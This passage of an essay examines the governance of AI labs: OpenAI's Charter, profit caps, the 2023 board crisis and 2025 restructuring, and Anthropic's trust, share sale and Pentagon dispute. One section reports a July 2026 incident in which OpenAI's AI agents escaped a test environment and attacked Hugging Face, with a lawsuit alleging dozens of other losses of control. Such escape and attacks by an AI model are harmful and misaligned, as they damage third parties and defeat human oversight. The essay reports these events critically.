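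This argument has some merit, given how little the ethics board seems to have done. Turner answers that a person at the table faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency, and with shares, friendships and a self-image that depend on the company. He also notes that Hassabis came to prefer a seat at the table only after Pichai refused him the alternative. *Book review*, a reader's assessment of Mallaby's history, attributes two ambitions to Hassabis, to understand nature for its own sake and to play a pivotal part when humanity meets another kind of intelligence. The second would give him a reason to stay near the most powerful models on almost any terms.

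Demis Hassabis's position at Google has certainly given him influence. The merger made him head of Google's AI research, and he went on to help write the company's AI principles. The clearest public result of that influence is the revision of February 2025, which removed Google's ban on weapons. Hassabis put his name to the change, although he had sold DeepMind on the condition that its work stay out of military hands.

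## OpenAI, Microsoft and the investors

Outsiders can compare OpenAI's promises with its conduct in much more detail than they can DeepMind's, because OpenAI's founders announced their aims on the first day, while DeepMind's put their conditions into a contract that neither side has published. From 2019 a nonprofit board also had legal control of the OpenAI business that raised the money, and outsiders can examine the one occasion when the board tried to use that control against the company's chief executive.

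### The announcement and the Charter

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and other donors had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI received only about $130 million in donations. Musk left the board in February 2018. Two months later OpenAI published its Charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

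| Subject | Announcement, 2015 | Charter, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, by building it or by helping others to |
| Money | No need to earn a financial return | A need for "substantial resources", with a promise to minimise conflicts of interest |
| Beneficiaries | Everyone, rather than shareholders | A "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity |
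| Power | AI spread as broadly and evenly as possible | No help for uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power" |
| Publication | Strong encouragement to publish, and any patents shared with the world | Less publishing in future for safety and security reasons, but more sharing of safety research |
| Other labs | Free collaboration | Cooperation, and in one case an end to competition |
| Own position | A leading research institution | A place "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" |

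In 2018 OpenAI still meant to serve humanity but had given up on two of its original means of doing so, open publication and freedom from the need for money. It gave them up more than a year before Microsoft invested, so Microsoft cannot have caused the change.

The founders may have had doubts about openness from the start. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on the day it came out, and that copy has the wording that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends at "as possible". Somebody probably edited the page later, although two versions may have gone out at once. If Conn's copy is the original, OpenAI's later secrecy is less of a break with its founding text than the current page suggests.

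The Charter's most unusual clause commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any rival project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared a late race that would leave no time for precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. Among the rocket enthusiasts, only Clarke had proposed anything like it, in his 1946 call to delay space travel by empires. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and would settle the terms case by case. It has never announced that any rival met the conditions.

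### A limit on profit

OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff, so in March 2019 it set up a company, OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. The multiple was 100 for the first investors. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would reach its cap at $1 billion. The nonprofit would get $4 billion if that investment earned $5 billion, and nothing if it earned $900 million.

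A cap of that size helps the public only if the company becomes enormously profitable, which the founders thought AGI might make possible. Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects the evidence, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". The post also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years and grows roughly sixfold in ten, so the limit would have steadily weakened.

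The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost money.

OpenAI also said that it would concentrate on developing technology, not commercial products, and hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling anything short of AGI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its work, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. In June 2020, little more than a year after setting out its plan, OpenAI began selling access to its language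 model GPT-3.

Microsoft eventually invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. In return it had a claim to about 49 per cent of the company's profits, according to The Decoder, as well as rights to use and sell OpenAI's models. Those rights did not extend to AGI, and Fortune (2025) explains that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. This gave the nonprofit leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. But the board could use the AGI clause only once, and it would be using it against the company that supplied most of OpenAI's computers.

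### November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The four said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal shortly before the public did.

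Investors and senior staff spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. The board instead appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, to run the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to Altman's return. Only D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board.

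Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal failed because the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's models and had the computers to run them, and Nadella said publicly that Microsoft could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. Many of the staff also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

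The signatories complained that the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The board's claim had some basis in the Charter, in which OpenAI had accepted that its mission might require it to give way to another project. But destroying the company in November 2023 would only have moved the same people to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board or Charter would have bound them. The directors faced much the same threat as the VfR, whose statutes the German Army had left alone while hiring the people it needed.

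The directors made things worse by giving the staff no detailed reasons for removing Altman. They were asking people to risk their jobs and savings over an accusation nobody could check. Toner said six months later that Altman had repeatedly misinformed the board, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm's review in March 2024 found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. If the directors had prepared their case better, they might have kept more of the staff. But they could not have taken back Microsoft's licence, which, together with the job offers, made the staff's threat to leave believable.

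### How the nonprofit almost lost control

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* attributes OpenAI's later restructuring to this crisis. Investors had seen that a board with no duty to them could dismiss the chief executive overnight. According to Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026), OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. That December, it proposed that the business run itself while the nonprofit did charitable work in health, education and science.

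The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, both supervise charities and could object. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to serve, in this case "all of humanity".

Critics, including former employees, asked both attorneys general to stop the plan. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* noted that OpenAI's articles of incorporation exclude "the private gain of any person", and quoted Altman as saying in 2017, "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to California that it was complying fully with the law and that many of the critics' legal arguments would fail if the facts were presented fairly. It had already changed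 the plan in early May 2025, when it announced after talks with the attorneys general that the nonprofit would stay in control.

### The agreement of October 2025

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and staff and other investors the remaining 47 per cent.

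The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, not from its 26 per cent. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's parallel conditions add several obligations:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must leave shareholders' financial interests out of it.
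- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk limits would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, a second Foundation director must also stay off the company's board.
- The company must report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission.
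- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors.

California has a right to notice of such changes but cannot veto them, and the Foundation's board can give up the special shares. The attorney general could still go to court, but would have only three weeks to prepare before the Foundation gave its consent.

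Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, but still contrary to the charity's purpose. The coalition points out that the rule about considering only the mission does not clearly cover matters such as lobbying. It also found that shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year by a two-thirds vote. If votes followed the stakes of October 2025, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required nine-tenths of the other shares, and Microsoft alone could have blocked it. The danger of such a removal is therefore small at present, but it will grow if new investors reduce the Foundation's share.

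The profit caps disappeared. In the earlier example, the investor whose $10 million earns $5 billion now keeps all of it, and the nonprofit benefits only through its own shares. The Foundation had previously held about 2 per cent of the company and a right to everything above the caps. Since OpenAI never published the caps, outsiders can't tell whether the exchange was fair to the Foundation. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so if it issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would take its value to about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed over caution, and a charity that is supposed to stop unsafe releases should probably not have such an incentive.

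OpenAI also gave up its leverage over Microsoft in two steps. The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced with the restructuring required an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI, and let Microsoft keep its rights to models until 2032 even if AGI came first. OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services. OpenAI (2026) then announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would run until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and noted that the companies had said two months earlier that it was unchanged. Microsoft's licence also became non-exclusive.

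Microsoft never took over OpenAI in the sense used for the rocket groups. It did not choose OpenAI's research, decide what OpenAI published or appoint its directors. OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft, because it can now sell through any cloud provider, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). But OpenAI depends on investors as a group more than ever, and the investors' terms led it to abandon the profit caps.

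### The first year under the conditions

In the autumn of 2026 campaigners published an *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company one year after the agreement. It is advocacy, and parts of it are careless. For example, it says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, were already gone by the end of 2024. Its facts about the boards, which can be compared with the agreement, are more useful.

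Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions. Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline and after a serious security incident that July. His appointment meets Delaware's condition of having two directors who are not on the company's board. It fits less well with California's text, which refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. OpenAI's own page had also described an existing director moving off the company's board. OpenAI appointed a newcomer instead, so no director serving on both boards had to give up a seat.

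OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make sure the mission and commercial success advance together. Its *Built to benefit everyone* calls the arrangement the "strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Shared directors at least know what the company is doing, which a separate charity board might not. But the power to dismiss the company's directors is a weak check when the people who hold it are mostly those same directors. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try in November 2023, but its failure supports his point.

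Some directors also own stakes in OpenAI's suppliers. According to the report card, which draws on documents from Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the agreement with California. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion. The Charter promised to minimise conflicts of this kind, though the stakes do not prove that OpenAI paid too much. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI's planned stock market listing. The Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors after a listing, but the new shareholders would have no reason to put the Charter first.

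The Foundation is now the largest American charity by assets. Its 2025 tax filing, obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), lists $140.2 billion of shares in the company and $26.8 billion of rights to more. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of its assets. The comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation had received the stake only in October and cannot easily sell it. Since then it has approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). American tax law would require a private foundation of that size to spend about $8 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation has a different legal status. It concentrates on disease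 research, reducing the risks of AI, and grants to civil society. This work benefits the public, as the work of most large charities does, but the Foundation is the only charity that can also stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

### Changes in the mission statement

Gioino compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings. The promise to share its plans and capabilities openly last appeared in the filing for 2017. In the filings for 2022 and 2023, the aim was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, which came out in November 2025, only one sentence remained: the mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

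Alnoor Ebrahim, the professor who noticed the change, thinks it will be harder to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. OpenAI answers that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The loss of "safely" probably matters less than Ebrahim fears, because the Charter had opened with nearly the same wording as the new mission since 2018, and the agreements with the two states put safety obligations in writing. The removal of the phrase about financial return is more significant, since OpenAI had by then given its investors uncapped shares.

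OpenAI has not amended the Charter, but its legal force is uncertain. Delaware says the company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In the California agreement, the company commits only to publishing the Charter, which "describes the principles" it will use. Not For Private Gain notes that the Charter's promise to stop competing would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

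In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work without mentioning the Charter or that promise. He wrote that he expected OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That keeps some of the original idea, but OpenAI could collaborate this way and still compete. By the test for postponed goals, the promise now has no date, budget or responsible person.

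### Musk's lawsuit and California's

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, dropped the case that June and sued again in August. He argued that he had given about $38 million to a charity and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business for their own gain. OpenAI published emails from 2017 to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company and control over it. By the time he sued, he owned a competitor, xAI. He was a poor representative of the public, though he may still have been right about the charity.

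The case went to trial in 2026 and did not undo the restructuring. Altman still runs the company, and the Foundation still has its stake and its right to appoint directors. Musk may have done more for the charity through an earlier bid than through the case. In January 2025, press reports put the Foundation's planned stake at about $30 billion. The next month, Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, and the board refused. The board would have struggled to defend the $30 billion figure after turning down more than three times as much.

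California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The case concerns an incident in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had made only 27 public. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, surrender profits, and pay penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

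OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem every major lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

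Bonta sued both the company and the Foundation, but he used unfair competition and public nuisance laws that apply to any business, so he did not have to prove that the Foundation's directors had neglected their charitable duties. The suit therefore does not yet test the 2025 agreement. The incident shows a limit of the Safety and Security Committee's clearest power, stopping a release, because the agents did the damage during testing. The committee can also review how OpenAI develops its models and require changes, so it had grounds to act earlier if it knew about the other incidents.

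### From a ban on military use to classified networks

Neither the announcement nor the Charter mentions armies or weapons. OpenAI's ban on military work came from its usage policies, which it could change at any time. Until January 2024, those policies prohibited weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then deleted the ban on military uses but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow national security work that fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency secure widely used software.

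In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, on defending American forces against drones. In mid-2025 it and Google were among the four companies that won Pentagon agreements to build prototypes. Microsoft made such sales easier in the October 2025 agreement, which let OpenAI serve national security customers on any company's cloud.

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after the government moved against Anthropic for insisting on limits. OpenAI said it would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make automated decisions with high stakes for individuals. But the contract permits all lawful purposes, and its clause on autonomous weapons applies where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Altman conceded the rushed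 deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal.

Critics objected that the Pentagon could change its own policies to escape the limits. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. It also said that it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software, and involve staff with security clearances. Outsiders have seen only the extracts of the contract that OpenAI chose to publish. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it kept more practical control than Google did two months later, when Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request.

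## Anthropic, its investors and the Pentagon

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, so they never had a charity to convert. The company says it exists to develop and maintain advanced AI in a "responsible" way, so that people are better off in the long run. That purpose includes building AI, so Anthropic can sell products and take investors' money without departing from it. Only the word "responsible" could rule anything out, and the statement does not define it.

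### The case for building what they feared

The founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, and thought that the companies building it faced few of the laws that restrain other dangerous industries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on its structure, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the founders therefore concluded Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales.

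Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) argues that useful safety research requires the most advanced models, and that commercial success helps to pay for them. It also argues that a company that matters in the market can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its precautions.

This argument resembles von Braun's later claim that Army money had been the only practical way to reach space. It is also hard to test, because nobody can observe what other labs would have done without Anthropic. Other labs adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, but *Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on the company's strategy, points out that they may have been responding to the same pressure from regulators. Competition from Anthropic may equally have made them hurry.

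By its own account, Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic put Claude on sale the following March. It has since competed to release the strongest models.

### Trustees without shares

Anthropic did not think that being a public benefit corporation was enough. The law lets such a company's directors weigh the public's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. The founders therefore wanted people with no money in the company to choose some of the directors. They wrote an early version of this arrangement, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into their first investment documents in 2021, and replaced it with the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023.

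Five trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which has almost no financial value but lets them elect directors. In 2023 Anthropic's board had five members. The trust was to elect one of them, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

The company's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, for one-year terms, after consulting the directors and the chief executive. They can ask the company for information, though it may withhold some, such as customers' secrets. Anthropic did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business. It described their role as, for example, making sure that managers had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of prioritizing a quick release.

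The trustees' backgrounds have changed. The first five included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND. Only the chair, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained from the original group in October 2026 (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The other three trustees were then Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That seems fair, since none of the four made a career in AI safety, which Anthropic had listed first among the kinds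 of expertise it wanted.

### The founders' single share

Before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic asked its shareholders in September 2026 to give the seven founders collective control of most votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, shows that, as a result, a company belonging to the founders holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

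The founders' economic stake is much smaller. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, and they have pledged to give away 80 per cent of that stake. They can do so without losing the 50.1 per cent, which Anthropic cannot dilute by issuing more stock.

This share lets the founders elect three of the seven directors and pass or defeat shareholder proposals. It does not let them choose the directors who belong to the trust. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The share lapses once fewer than three founders have been at the company for 90 days in a row.

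On paper, the trust elects the other four directors, which gives it its majority. But *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the trust nominates the fourth director but can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is a co-founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

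The trust and the founders can therefore each fill three seats freely, and the seventh director has to be acceptable to both. This gives the trust less power than the majority Anthropic described in 2023, although the founders cannot fill the seventh seat without the trust's agreement.

The trust has also been slow to use its power. In February 2026 it gained the right to elect four of the seven directors, but it did not appoint the fourth, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, until 14 April. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and under the company's charter the chief executive broke ties.

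### Who would have to agree before the trust lost its power

To take away the trust's right to elect directors in 2023, investors would have needed either the trustees' agreement or a supermajority of stockholders large enough to overrule them. Trustees who agreed could make the change with the stockholders or, while the trust still lacked a majority, with the company's directors. Anthropic called the supermajority rule a "failsafe" and said that the threshold would rise as the trust gained power, but its announcement gave no percentages. If the threshold had been 80 per cent, for example, stockholders with just over a fifth of the votes could have blocked a change that the trustees opposed.

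Now suppose that the trust's directors hold back a profitable model in 2027, and that Amazon, Google and every public shareholder want the trust gone:

1. Amazon and Google cannot vote on it in the ordinary way, because their shares carry no votes except where the law requires them.
2. All the public shareholders together have 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so they lose unless the founders join them.
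3. At least four of the seven founders would have to agree to use their share against the trust.
4. The employees would have to agree as well. They are to receive special shares, called Class E, which vote only on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

No trustee appears on this list. If Mowshowitz is right, four founders and enough of the staff could end the trust's power even if the trustees objected.

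If the founders were evenly divided, their share would instead split in the same proportions as the public vote, so a proposal backed by 70 per cent of the public's shares would get 70 per cent of the whole general vote. Once the founders' share has lapsed, public shareholders will decide general votes themselves, but the trust's right to elect directors has no end date. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder.

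*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, June 2026) reported on a Harvard Law School paper according to which outside investors are the danger. The founders' share largely removes that danger while it lasts, but it makes the trust depend on the founders and employees. Employees are not neutral either. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff, many of whom were about to sell shares, sided with Sam Altman against the nonprofit's board.

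Outsiders had little chance to study any of this before the filing. The charter that loops read in early October had no clause for overriding the trust without its consent, so any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. On 22 October a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. By then, Anthropic had spent three years citing the trust as evidence of its good intentions.

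### The share sale of November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first*). The offer price was $83, which valued the company at about $1.4 trillion. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, breaks down the money:

| Part of the sale | Amount |
|---|---|
| Public offering | about $81 billion |
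| Private sale to seven companies | $26 billion |
| Total with the banks' option to buy extra shares | nearly $120 billion |
| What Anthropic expects to keep | about $117 billion |

The seven private buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Five of them already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Google paid about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. Google's and AMD's purchases counted towards money they had already promised, so Anthropic got that cash sooner but can draw less from them later. After the sale Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent.

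None of these companies gained ordinary voting rights, so this was not a takeover like Google's purchase of DeepMind. But the suppliers among them are patrons, because Anthropic cannot train its models without their chips and computers. It has signed commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic has plenty of cash for now, but it signed the contracts expecting fast growth, and a long pause in developing or selling models would make it much harder to pay for them.

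These contracts also give the suppliers rights, for example over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used those rights to put pressure on Anthropic, though suppliers may never need to, because Anthropic's managers know what the company owes them.

Anthropic also set aside about 5 per cent of its stock, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, for a Public Benefit Fund. Like the OpenAI Foundation's grants, this money could do a lot of good without affecting how the company develops AI.

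### Who could enforce the public purpose

The clearest use of the public benefit corporation is to let directors turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they thought he would run the company badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. This legal form allows directors to protect the public but does not ensure that they will.

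Delaware law lets only stockholders sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the public purpose. In a private company they need 2 per cent of the shares, which for Anthropic would have cost about $28 billion at the offer price. In a listed company they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 of Anthropic's shares. The listing has made a lawsuit far easier to bring, but it would still be hard to win. The law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no sensible person could have approved it. Most shareholders rich enough to sue would also prefer more profit to more caution.

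The trust has a similar weakness. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They mention no such right for the public. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has no charity above it for state attorneys general to supervise.

Gadinis doubts that the trust can hold the company to its mission beyond a certain point. The trustees cannot make everyday decisions. If they disagree with the directors, they have to go through the effort of removing them, and they may not be able to remove a majority. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, under the prospectus too, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

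Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says profit can be measured, but nobody has agreed on how to measure benefit to humanity. She adds that people in Silicon Valley tend to believe that whatever they are building is good for humanity. She expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School and his colleague Lucian Bebchuk have argued that executives have little reason to serve the public beyond what suits their shareholders. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) interviewed Tallarita about what could make a safety commitment last when it cuts into profit. The founders' share partly answers the general argument because it frees managers from shareholders' votes, though not from their contracts, competitors or own ambitions.

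### Two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic had already faced one costly test from a customer, the Pentagon. It was open to military work. In November 2024 it agreed with Amazon and the data company Palantir to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies, and in July 2025 it won one of four Pentagon agreements, each worth up to $200 million. At the start of 2026 Claude was the only leading model in use on the military's classified networks.

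Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. After its January 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon wanted every supplier to accept "any lawful use" instead. Officials said they had no interest in either excluded use, but that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do.

This argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's managers. Dario Amodei answered that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons by themselves, and that the law had not caught up with AI. For example, agencies can legally buy large amounts of data about citizens, and AI can assemble it into a picture of almost anyone's life. Also, if the Pentagon had no wish to do these things, agreeing not to do them would have made little practical difference to it.

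The dispute then moved quickly:

- **24 February 2026.** The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would cancel the agreement and declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to cooperate.
- **26 February.** Amodei refused in public. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.
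- **27 February.** President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, and OpenAI reached its own agreement that night.
- **9 March.** Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., after the Pentagon had made the designation formal.
- **26 March.** In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures for the time being, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".
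- **8 April.** An appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation that rested on another law, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts.
- **27 August.** A federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which relies on filings and court records instead of press reports.

The government had normally used supply-chain rules against companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation threatened far more than the $200 million. Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Nvidia all sell to the military, so on his reading Anthropic would have lost the companies that supply its computers. The law was narrower than that, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept offering Claude to customers outside the Pentagon. That May, a commentary in Fortune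 (2026) by a law professor who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission put the possible loss at hundreds of millions of dollars. The commentary also noted that the case was unusual, because technology companies usually invoke free speech to escape responsibility to the public.

Anthropic has won the legal argument unless a higher court reverses the August ruling. The ruling struck down the punishment, but it does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Anthropic was not among the eight suppliers the Pentagon named for its classified networks on 1 May. Relations with the White House have improved, at least in public, and Amodei was among the executives at Trump's press briefing on AI on 29 September.

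### What held in February

The contract gave Anthropic specific terms to defend, but it could not have protected the company on its own, because the Pentagon was free to end the agreement and was threatening to do so.

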